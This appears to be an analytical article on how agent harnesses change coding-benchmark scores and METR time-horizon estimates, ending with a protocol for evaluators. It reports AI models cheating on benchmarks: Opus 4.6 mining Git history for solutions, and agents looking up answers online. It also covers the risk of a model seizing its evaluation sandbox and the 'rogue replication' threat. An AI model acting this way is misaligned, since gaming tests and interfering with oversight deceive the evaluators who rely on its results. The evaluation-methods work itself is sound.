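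The HAL team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve for all models on its leaderboard. Kapoor writes that the jump with Opus 4.5 shows this assumption may no longer hold.

### SWE-bench Pro: tracing 45.9% and 55.4%

SWE-bench Pro tests models on repairs and new features for real software projects. On average, the solutions change 107 lines in four files. Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that the harness can matter a lot, because Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. However, the two figures come from very different sources.

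The lower score comes from the benchmark's makers. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, give or take 3.6 points, on the 731 public tasks. Scale ran the model in SWE-Agent. Test conditions vary across the leaderboard. Scale gave some models up to 250 turns with no cost limit and others 50 turns with a cost cap, and it ran some newer models in mini-SWE-agent.

The higher figure, 55.4%, is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, but Morph's current page on the benchmark gives no score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Quesma (2026) included the figure in a chart in April and marked it as self-reported, but didn't give the number of turns, the cost limit or the reasoning setting. Nobody can therefore tell whether only the harness changed between the two runs. If the 55.4% has about the same margin of error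 as Scale's figure, the gap of 9.5 points is too large to be chance alone, but a larger budget could account for some or all of it.

Zhang and colleagues argue from the pair that changing the harness made about twice as much difference as changing the model, since the six leading models on Scale's leaderboard at the time were only 4.9 points apart. But they are comparing six scores from one evaluator with a single score that no independent evaluator has confirmed.

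Other models make it possible to check whether self-reported scores are usually higher than Scale's. The self-reported figures below come from Quesma and Morph:

| Model | Scale's harness | Scale's score | Self-reported score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Agent | 45.9 | 55.4 | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Agent | 41.0 | 56.4 | +15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 51.9 | 53.4 | +1.5 |
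| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 46.1 | 54.2 | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1 | 57.7 | −1.4 |

For the GPT and Claude models that Scale ran in SWE-Agent, the developers reported scores 10 to 15 points higher than Scale's. The gap almost disappeared for the later models, which Scale ran in mini-SWE-agent. If the gap came mainly from models fitting their native harnesses closely, the later models should have lost at least as much in mini-SWE-agent, which is simpler. The pattern suggests that SWE-Agent, or the settings Scale used with it, lowered the models' scores. Five models are too few to establish this, and the table mixes different models, reasoning settings and budgets.

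Cheating may also have narrowed the gap for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's test environments contained each project's full Git history, including the official solution. SWE-Agent hides the history folder when it lists files, but mini-SWE-agent did not. According to Morph, a bug report from March 2026 found that Opus 4.6 had exploited the history in 21 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Scale has not disclosed whether its runs used the corrected version. Cheating is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4, because an audit by the company Datacurve flagged Claude models for it but not GPT-5.4.

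Claude Code showed no consistent advantage in a small test with open models from other developers. Morph reports that a group called imec aistack ran two models on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks respectively, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. A test of this size could miss a gap of 10 points.

### Why Opus 4.5 gained so much on one benchmark and nothing on another

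The most likely reason is the difference in quality between the neutral harnesses. METR compared Claude Code with the better of two harnesses that it maintains for this purpose. The Princeton team compared Claude Code with a harness whose instructions the team had written for much weaker models.

Other HAL results show how much a poor choice of neutral harness can lower scores. Zhang and colleagues report that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Neither harness was native to either model. Both models lost 34 points, almost as much as Opus 4.5 lost in CORE-Agent. Because the two drops are equal, the interaction between model and harness is zero by the test for fit. A gap of more than 30 points can therefore occur without any special fit between a model and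 its developer's harness.

The tasks probably matter too. METR points out that its tasks leave the agent to work alone, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex. But the agent gets no help on CORE-Bench either, and Opus 4.5 did very well in Claude Code there, so the lack of a user can't fully explain the results. Much of the work on CORE-Bench is getting other people's research code to run despite missing packages and conflicting versions. Claude Code may be particularly good at this, or CORE-Agent particularly bad. Arjmandi's opposite results for repository and contest tasks also suggest that the better harness may depend on the kind of task.

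Differences in grading and repetition make the results of the three comparisons harder to compare. METR corrected faulty scores in its native runs before comparing harnesses, while HAL corrected only the answers from Claude Code and left the CORE-Agent score unchanged. Datacurve reported after an audit of SWE-bench Pro that the automatic grader accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, but Scale has not confirmed these figures. Error rates that high would make a real difference between two harnesses harder to detect. They could also create a false difference if the agent in one harness more often solved problems in ways that the tests did not account for.

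## How a harness mismatch changes a capability estimate

A harness that lowers a model's success rate by a few points can take hours off its time horizon. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small drop at every task length greatly reduces the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

### From lost points to lost hours

METR fits the same kind of curve to every model's results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the formula:

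p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and METR estimates it separately for each model. The function σ turns log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, into a probability. Log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance of success, 1.386 at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and −0.405 at 40% (odds of 2 to 3).

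The formula is easier to use with task length counted in doublings:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)

The number b is the fall in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Suppose a badly matched harness lowers the log-odds by the same amount, d, on tasks of every length. The model then has an even chance of success where b × log₂(h / t) − d = 0, which gives a new time horizon of h × 2^(−d/b), shorter by d/b doublings. A flatter curve has a smaller b, so the same d shortens the time horizon by more.

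Claude Opus 4.5 has an unusually flat curve of success rate against task length. Using its old suite of 170 tasks, METR put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. These figures appear in METR's announcement, reposted in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*, and in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The log-odds of success fall by 1.386 over the 3.42 doublings between 27 and 289 minutes, so the slope b is about 0.405 per doubling.

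A fall from 50% to 40% is also a loss of 0.405 in log-odds, so it halves the time horizon. The table shows this and some other losses. The last column converts them into time on METR's trend, using METR's doubling times from January 2026, which are 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023.

| Success rate on tasks of 4 h 49 min | Loss in log-odds | New time horizon | Equivalent progress |
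|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no loss) | 0 | 4 h 49 min | none |
| 48% | 0.08 | 4 h 12 min | 18 to 26 days |
| 45% | 0.20 | 3 h 25 min | 44 to 65 days |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2 h 24 min | 89 to 131 days |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1 h 8 min | 6 to 9 months |

A harness that lowers Opus 4.5's score by 10 points would therefore make it look like a model from three to four months earlier. A 5-point loss, about the smallest that a test on 445 tasks can detect, would cut its estimated time horizon by about 30%.

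### How far to trust the slope

The calculation assumes that one slope describes the model at every task length. Comparing the two published horizons doesn't test this assumption, because METR calculates both from the same fitted curve.

The slope of 0.405 is probably too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until March 2026 a mistake in the fitting procedure slightly flattened every model's curve, and the figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction. Occasional failures on trivial tasks also flatten the curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. With the steeper curve, a 10-point loss shortens the time horizon by about a third instead of half.

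METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method it tested. Its figures for Opus 4.6 under this method imply a slope (b) of about 0.58. With that slope, a fall in success rate from 50% to 40% cuts the time horizon by 38%, and a fall to 45% cuts it by 21%. It is therefore safer to say that a 10-point fall cuts the time horizon by a third to a half than to say it cuts it by half.

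The true relation between task length and difficulty may not be a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Nearly all of the range used for Opus 4.5 lies in the linear part, so the example holds up fairly well. But if a model's time horizon is around 30 minutes, a small loss in performance could reduce it to a few minutes.

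The old suite also had few tasks in the range that matters, with only 14 that took people between 1 and 4 hours, according to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*. A harness that makes a model fail one or two of them lowers its success rate in that range by about 10 points. Opus 4.5's success rate also didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer. According to a commenter in the thread about its time horizon, it solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16.

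### Losses that depend on task length

A mismatch can affect performance differently at different task lengths. Poor compaction, for instance, mostly hurts on long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harness doesn't affect Opus 4.5 on tasks of up to an hour, but lowers its log-odds of success by an extra 0.2 for each doubling of task length beyond that. Its 50% horizon would fall from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 2 hours 50 minutes, while its 80% horizon would stay at 27 minutes.

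In an experiment with Opus 4.6, METR found that failures on very easy tasks can lengthen the estimated 50% time horizon of a model near the limit of the task suite, because they flatten the fitted curve. A harness that occasionally garbles a tool call on these tasks could therefore make such a model fail more often but appear to have a longer time horizon.

### Why other benchmarks' gaps don't convert

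The effect of a gap on a time horizon depends on the success rates as well as the number of points, so a gap from one of the studies described earlier can't be put straight into the formula. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of Liu and Han's larger set in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Those 2 points are a difference of 0.36 in log-odds, the same as a fall from 50% to 41%. With Opus 4.5's slope, they would cut a time horizon by 46%, whereas a fall from 50% to 48% would cut it by 13%. Neither figure would be a sound estimate for Opus 5.5, because the difference between the two harnesses amounts to so few tasks.

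The loss d and the slope b also have to come from the same tasks. How long a task takes humans only loosely predicts how hard it is for AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long. This variation in difficulty makes METR's curve shallow. On a benchmark with more uniform tasks, the curve would be steeper, and the same harness fault would lower the score by a different number of points.

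Benchmarks even measure human working time differently. SWE-bench Verified's time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's human testers start without that knowledge, and when Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't convert to hours at all, because they measure how efficiently a model plays rather than how often it succeeds.

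The best evidence about time horizons comes from changes of harness on METR's own tasks. Besides its tests of Claude Code and Codex, METR made a less conspicuous comparison when it moved from Vivaria, its in-house software for running evaluations, to Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks in both:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
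| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

METR compared the scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference between the harnesses only for GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI. METR considers this reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. But on the new suite, o3 scored about the same in both harnesses (116 and 119 minutes), so the effect was either small or specific to certain tasks. Neither harness was native to any of these models.

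### Safety tests that pass when they should fail

Many developers have committed to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. A test meant to rule out such a capability has to err toward overestimating the model. If the harness keeps a model from showing everything it can do, the test may wrongly rule out the capability, and the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

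METR's confidence intervals don't account for error from a harness mismatch, because every bootstrap sample uses results from the same harness. The interval for Opus 4.5 is very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but it still doesn't include this error.

Testing a model in its native harness can still underestimate its capability. Developers build these harnesses for ordinary customers, who want quick and affordable help and can step in when the agent goes wrong. Someone with a single purpose could write a specialised harness, pay for more tokens, or run many attempts and keep the best. Osmani noted that Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a custom harness than in Claude Code. Even the higher of a model's native-harness and neutral-harness scores is only a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve.

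### Rankings and trends

A neutral harness can change the ranking of models only if some are more portable than others, meaning they lose less performance in it. In METR's move to Inspect, Sonnet 4.5's lead over o3 grew from 30% to 110%, although much of that may be chance. METR's estimates for different models share much of their error because all the models attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. But this doesn't reduce the error from differences in portability. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) advises readers not to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. At Opus 4.5's slope, a portability gap of only 1.4 to 2.7 points would produce leads of that size.

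The trend over time is less sensitive to a mismatch. A constant mismatch lowers every model's time horizon by the same number of doublings, so the growth rate is unchanged. But suppose the true time horizon doubles every 131 days, or 5.6 times in two years. If models become more closely fitted to their native harnesses, and the loss in a neutral harness grows from zero to one doubling over those two years, an evaluator will measure 4.6 doublings and report a doubling time of 160 days. If the loss instead shrinks from one doubling to zero, the evaluator will report 111 days. These errors are about as large as the effect of METR's new task suite, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

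METR has never held the harness completely fixed. An earlier version of its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describes one basic harness for most models and a slightly different one for o1-preview and o1, which struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. Adapting the harness keeps a mismatch from building up, but it also makes the trend depend partly on how well METR chooses each harness.

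People act on changes in such trends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR investigation from November 2026, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the newer models also suited the benchmarks' harnesses better, that would account for part of the acceleration. METR also had estimates from staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model. They estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model. These self-reports are weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, but they don't depend on the benchmarks' harnesses.

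### Reading a native score too broadly

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model will perform as well in any harness as it does in its native one. A company that reads a Claude Code result and then puts the model into its own customer-service software, with different tools and no compaction, may get much worse results. The native score is the right one for people who use Claude Code and for safety evaluators who need to know what the model can do under good conditions. For anyone else, it is closer to an upper estimate.

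The kind of task usually matters far more than the harness. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, a difference of five to seven doublings. Tasks are also harder when they are messy, for example when the goal is vague or several things happen at once. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 such features. Each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8%. No task had more than 8 of them, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

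METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the evaluation to much longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research. A better harness might improve these results, but it is unlikely to close the gap between benchmark performance and real research.

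### The margin in one safety evaluation

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how much a harness error can matter to a safety conclusion. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to pose either of two dangers within the next six months: speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources to run itself and evades attempts to shut it down.

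METR started from the model's measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models, and projected the time horizon forward. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI already had models this capable in internal use. The 97.5th percentile of the projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for either danger.

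The model's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, which gives a slope of 0.57. With it, each distance from 20 hours can be expressed as the number of points that a better harness would have to add to a 50% success rate:

| Figure in METR's argument | Time horizon | Doublings below 20 hours | Points needed to reach 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the model | 2 h 42 min | 2.9 | 34 |
| Upper end of the interval | 5 h 50 min | 1.8 | 23 |
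| Worst case for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min | 0.6 | 8 |

The conclusion about the model itself was therefore very safe. For it to be wrong, METR's harness would have had to understate the model's ability by about as much as CORE-Agent apparently understated Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench. The worst case for future models had a much smaller margin, which a mismatch of 8 points would have eliminated. A doubling of the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) could not rule out for a Codex version of GPT-5, would have raised the worst case to almost 27 hours.

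The same margin also had to cover other errors. METR found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear, and removing them raised the model's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the growth rate should hardly change. If the worst case also rises by that proportion, it reaches about 17 hours, and the margin left for a harness error shrinks to 3 points. METR warns that this correction is biased upwards because METR looked for faults only in failed runs.

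The thin margin is less worrying for two reasons. First, METR tried Codex, the most obvious source of hidden ability, and the model did worse there. Second, reaching 20 hours would not by itself have made the model dangerous. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, since checking an agent's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also observed that agents which solved hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

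The 8 points can be compared with the effect of METR's change of tasks two months later, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, or 0.63 doublings. That is slightly more than the distance between the worst case and 20 hours. The 20-hour level would presumably have to rise on the new scale too, so this doesn't overturn the conclusion. But a harness error large enough to use up the margin would have been no larger than the effect of an ordinary revision of the benchmark.

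## How evaluators can choose a harness and report the result

The right harness depends on what the score is for. A safety evaluator needs to know the most a model can do. A company choosing between two models wants to compare them under the same conditions, and a programmer who works in Codex mainly cares how well a model does there. Evaluators have five practical options.

### One neutral harness for every model

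In a shared neutral harness, every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits, so a developer can't raise its model's score by building better agent software. The evaluator controls the code, can record every command and decides when anything changes. Adding a model takes fairly little work.

Without such a standard, published scores are hard to compare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that earlier work had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness on only two of nine benchmarks. Their own leaderboard, HAL, standardises the infrastructure around the harness: starting virtual machines, logging requests, counting costs and scoring answers. It can run any agent that has a small Python interface. They used it to run 21,730 attempts with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Several benchmarks had both a specialised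 harness and a general-purpose one, so they could still vary the harness.

However, the same harness may not suit every model equally well. It can also go out of date, as CORE-Agent may have done, and an evaluator who uses no other harness has no way to notice.

### Each model's native harness

A native harness shows what customers get, and it avoids many mismatches in tools and context handling. It may also lead the model to do more work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond bug fixing, Claude and GPT models did notably better in Claude Code and Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and they explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. That count may exaggerate the difference, because a single shell command in mini-SWE-agent can do several things.

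But comparing native scores ranks products, not models alone. It also makes the evaluator depend on the developer, who decides what goes into the harness and when it changes. Costs can rise too. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of three harnesses cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

An evaluator who uses the developer's own product also sees less of what the model does. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can run Claude Code and Codex inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's commands. Inspect records every request to the model, but the product runs its own shell and file tools, and Inspect gets their results only from what the product sends back. UK AISI's guide to this setup, *Agent Bridge*, warns that a capable model might take control of the sandbox and interfere with the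 connection. For a reliable record of tool calls, UK AISI recommends an agent built in Inspect itself, such as its ReAct loop. For safety evaluators, the harness that brings out a model's full ability may therefore give a less trustworthy record of its actions.

### Both, reported separately

Running both a native and a neutral harness shows how large the gap is and lets readers use the score relevant to them, which is why ARC Prize now publishes two. This has also become easier with Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a software package that runs Claude Code and Codex within Inspect, with the usual logs and limits on tokens and time. The package added mini-SWE-agent in February 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026), so evaluators can now run both kinds of harness with the same tasks and scoring.

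The cost is roughly double, and people may quote whichever number suits them.

### The best score over several harnesses

A safety evaluator can try several harnesses and keep the highest score, as someone who wants to misuse the model might.

However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a share *f* of task outcomes changes between two identical runs, the chance error in one run's score on *n* tasks has a standard deviation of √(*f*/2*n*). In Liu and Han's reruns, *f* was about 13%, which gives 3.8 points for 45 tasks and 1.2 points for 445. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true one, on average, if all the harnesses were equally good:

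| Harnesses tried once each | 45 tasks | 445 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |

The bias shrinks if one harness is clearly better than the rest. An evaluator can remove the bias by using one set of runs to choose the harness and reporting the score from a fresh run. METR chooses a harness on separate development tasks, which also removes the bias.

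Counting a task as solved if *any* harness solved it inflates the score much more. If 13% of task outcomes change between runs, even two runs of the same harness would together score 6.5 points higher than one. This combined score may be a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. The evaluator should label it as a score for several attempts.

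### A neutral harness adjusted to the model

An evaluator can also keep a neutral harness but adapt its interface to the model, much as Cursor did with its tools for OpenAI's Codex model. For a GPT model, the evaluator could offer apply_patch, retain reasoning, use OpenAI's compaction and return the `phase` labels. For Claude, it could use the tool schemas that Anthropic publishes. This removes the mismatches that are easiest to fix, while the evaluator still controls the loop and the logs.

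Adjusting the harness for each model means the conditions are no longer identical, so evaluators have to decide how much adjustment is fair. A reasonable rule would allow changes to tool formats and memory, forbid advice on how to solve the tasks, and give every model the same amount of tuning time. Even then, an evaluator might fit the harness to GPT better than to Claude, because OpenAI's guides cover far more of these details than Anthropic's page on trained-in tools.

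For comparisons between developers, this is probably the best compromise if the evaluator can take on the work. It still needs an occasional check against the native harness, because matching the documented formats may not reproduce everything the model learned in training.

### A native harness is a moving target

Developers can release several versions of a harness during a single evaluation. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 12.4 releases a week for Codex and 18 for OpenCode, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. These figures probably overstate how often ordinary users get a new version. Alibaba's Qwen Code had 288 releases in about 200 days, but only about 40 were stable, which is still about one every five days.

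To measure the effect, the researchers ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. In each release, the model attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Token use grew from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

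Some of the 35 releases probably did differ in performance, but by less than the 16-point gap between the best and worst scores suggests. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a chance error of about 2.5 points in each release's average. With an error that size, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically be about 10 points apart. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that chance cannot explain the changes in score, because the first runs as a group scored about the same as the second runs, but that comparison only rules out a general shift between the two sets of runs.

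The growth in token use is much clearer, and it could matter to an evaluator with a fixed budget. One release came out a day after its predecessor and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. The researchers also had to leave out one release because a bug severely restricted the model's tools. The bug would have affected the results of anyone who evaluated a model in that release.

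Liu and Han's small test of a year-old Claude Code suggests that the differences may be smaller in a mature product. Ben Sghaier and colleagues could not include Claude Code in their study because Anthropic doesn't publish its full source code.

### What fixing the version achieves

Using one exact release throughout an evaluation prevents an update from changing the conditions halfway through and lets others repeat the test. Inspect SWE downloads the current stable version unless the evaluator specifies another, according to the *Claude Code* page of Meridian's documentation. Liu and Han list their versions carefully, but they used Claude Code releases ranging from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 across their models.

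Even if evaluators use a fixed release of the harness, the developer can still make changes on its servers. OpenAI can change how its compaction service condenses a conversation without changing Codex. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same address without notice. The software that connects the harness to the benchmark changes too. Meridian Labs released five versions of its package in eight days in early 2026.

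Over several years, an unchanged harness may also suit newer models less well. If an evaluator updates it, higher scores can come from the better harness as well as from better models. The evaluator can separate the two effects by running some older models in both the old and new versions at each update, as METR did when it moved to Inspect.

### What official bodies ask for

UK AISI's explanation of elicitation lists putting a model in an agent harness as one way to find the model's full abilities, along with better prompts, external tools and choosing the best of several answers. *Agent Bridge* explains how to connect product agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to Inspect. Its advice on choosing between these and Inspect's own agents covers security and reliable records, but not which gives the fairer estimate of ability.

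UK AISI reports that it helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt its open-source sandbox tools. These tools isolate the commands that an agent runs, but evaluators still choose the harness.

The European Union has more explicit rules, although they apply to developers, not independent evaluators. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to minimise under-elicitation. They may adapt scaffolding and tools, for example.

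The elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way its developer expects people to use it. These requirements could call for different harnesses. A developer may well expect people to use a coding model in its native harness, while a skilled attacker could build a specialised one. The duty, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, does not specify either harness.

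The definitions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) would support a careful comparison of results from two harnesses, but they don't specifically call for one. Their examples of evidence that a result is valid include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of what the model did. The Code also suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use. For reproducibility, developers may securely give the EU's AI Office their evaluation code and elicitation techniques, so regulators could receive details that the public never sees.

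### Proposals for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to treat the harness as part of the experiment and disclose how it builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. They also want studies that vary the harness to report how many pairs of models switch order in the ranking. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ask evaluators to report the exact harness version, token use and tool use alongside the score.

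Disclosure alone doesn't make scores comparable, because readers may know exactly how two harnesses differ and still not know how much each difference affects the scores. For Claude Code, disclosure is also incomplete, since an outside evaluator can give the version number and record the requests but can't publish the full source.

Logs can reveal faults that a list of settings would not show. After paying for their runs, Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that a customer-service harness had leaked benchmark data to the agent. They excluded that harness's results and published the logs from the project. Other logs showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks.

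### A protocol for one model

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a new Claude model on 445 programming tasks, with Claude Code as the native harness and mini-SWE-agent as the neutral one, both running in Inspect. Before the main runs, the evaluator writes down the budgets, the main comparison and the rule for scoring unfinished attempts. Arjmandi's results show why the scoring rule must be set in advance, since a different rule for timeouts would have changed the gap by several points.

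Next, the evaluator runs about ten easy tasks to check that the setup works, plus one long enough to trigger compaction in Claude Code. The evaluator reads the requests sent to the model and confirms that commands run, files change, earlier reasoning is preserved and the grader receives the finished work. These tasks should not count towards the final score.

Inspect's defaults make this check especially important. The bridge between Claude Code and the model ignores Claude Code's settings for reasoning effort and output length, so the evaluator has to set them in Inspect or configure the bridge to pass them on. The bridge also drops the request headers that switch on Anthropic's beta features, unless the evaluator allows them. Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but Inspect sends those requests to the main model by default. Inspect SWE also retries refusals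 and crashes up to three times, and mini-SWE-agent should get the same number of attempts.

Codex needs different checks. The bridge rejects any request that relies on a response stored at OpenAI, so Codex has to send the whole conversation with each request. In Codex, most current GPT models call outside tools by writing JavaScript. The bridge blocks those calls by default, so a model could fail every task that depends on a tool the evaluator supplied.

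After fixing any faults, the evaluator runs each harness twice on all 445 tasks with the same limits, mixing the four runs in random order so that a change on Anthropic's servers will affect both harnesses about equally. The 1,780 attempts would cost about $3,300 at HAL's average price, though long tasks with a current frontier model could cost far more. An evaluator with less money could use fewer tasks and accept a wider interval, but should keep the reruns.

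Here is an invented result:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 66.1% | 61.8% | +4.3 |
| Rerun | 64.9% | 63.1% | +1.8 |
| Average | 65.5% | 62.5% | +3.0 |

With this many tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference would be roughly 0.5 to 5.5 points. The evaluator could report that the model probably does a little better in Claude Code, but couldn't attribute the gap to training. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have seen a gap more than twice as large as the one in the rerun.

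The evaluator then reads the logs of tasks where the two harnesses gave different results, regardless of which did better. Looking only at the native harness's failures, as METR did, tends to raise the native score. The logs of some tasks that both harnesses solved are also worth reading, because cheating and lenient grading show up as successes.

Some failures come from the product and others from the evaluator's adapter. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that services started by Codex stop when its terminal session ends, so it fails Terminal-Bench tasks that need a service to keep running. Codex's customers would have the same problem, so a score for the product should count these failures. But they are weak evidence about the model's ability, so a safety evaluator should repeat those tasks in a harness that keeps services running. If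 the adapter had stopped the services, the evaluator would need to repair it and repeat the affected tasks in every run.

The published report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, provider, dates of the runs and reasoning effort |
| Harness | Exact release, prompts, and any tools added or removed |
| Connection | Adapter version, and any settings it dropped or translated |
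| Context | Window size, treatment of past reasoning, and when and how compaction happens |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and steps, actual use, and scoring of unfinished attempts |
| Repeats | Every run's score, retries, and the interval for the difference |
| Failures | Number of each kind, and which ones the evaluator repaired |

Evaluators should report context settings, because these can change the score even when the model and harness stay the same. In Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness*, which used a context window of only 20,480 tokens, changing how one harness handled old tool results and stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

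### What developers would need to disclose

Evaluators can find many faults themselves, but they can't see how a developer trained a model, so they need the developer to tell them which harnesses and tool schemas it used in post-training and roughly how much of the training took place in each. They also need to know when the developer changes a service the harness relies on, such as compaction. If these details are commercially sensitive, the developer could share them with the evaluator in confidence.

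Developers should also name the harness, version and context settings behind every score they publish. DeepSeek already does much of this. It ran most of its coding benchmarks in its own harness's Minimal mode and names the exceptions, such as a security benchmark for which it used Claude Code because of how Claude Code compacts sessions. It also reported separate results for four versions of Claude Code. Readers can see that the harness varied and take that into account when they judge the headline scores.

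Developers could also train one copy of a model in the native harness and another in a mixture of harnesses, then publish how the two compare. This is the one test of training that outsiders can't run on Claude or GPT. Using a smaller model would make it affordable, though the result might not carry over fully to the largest ones.
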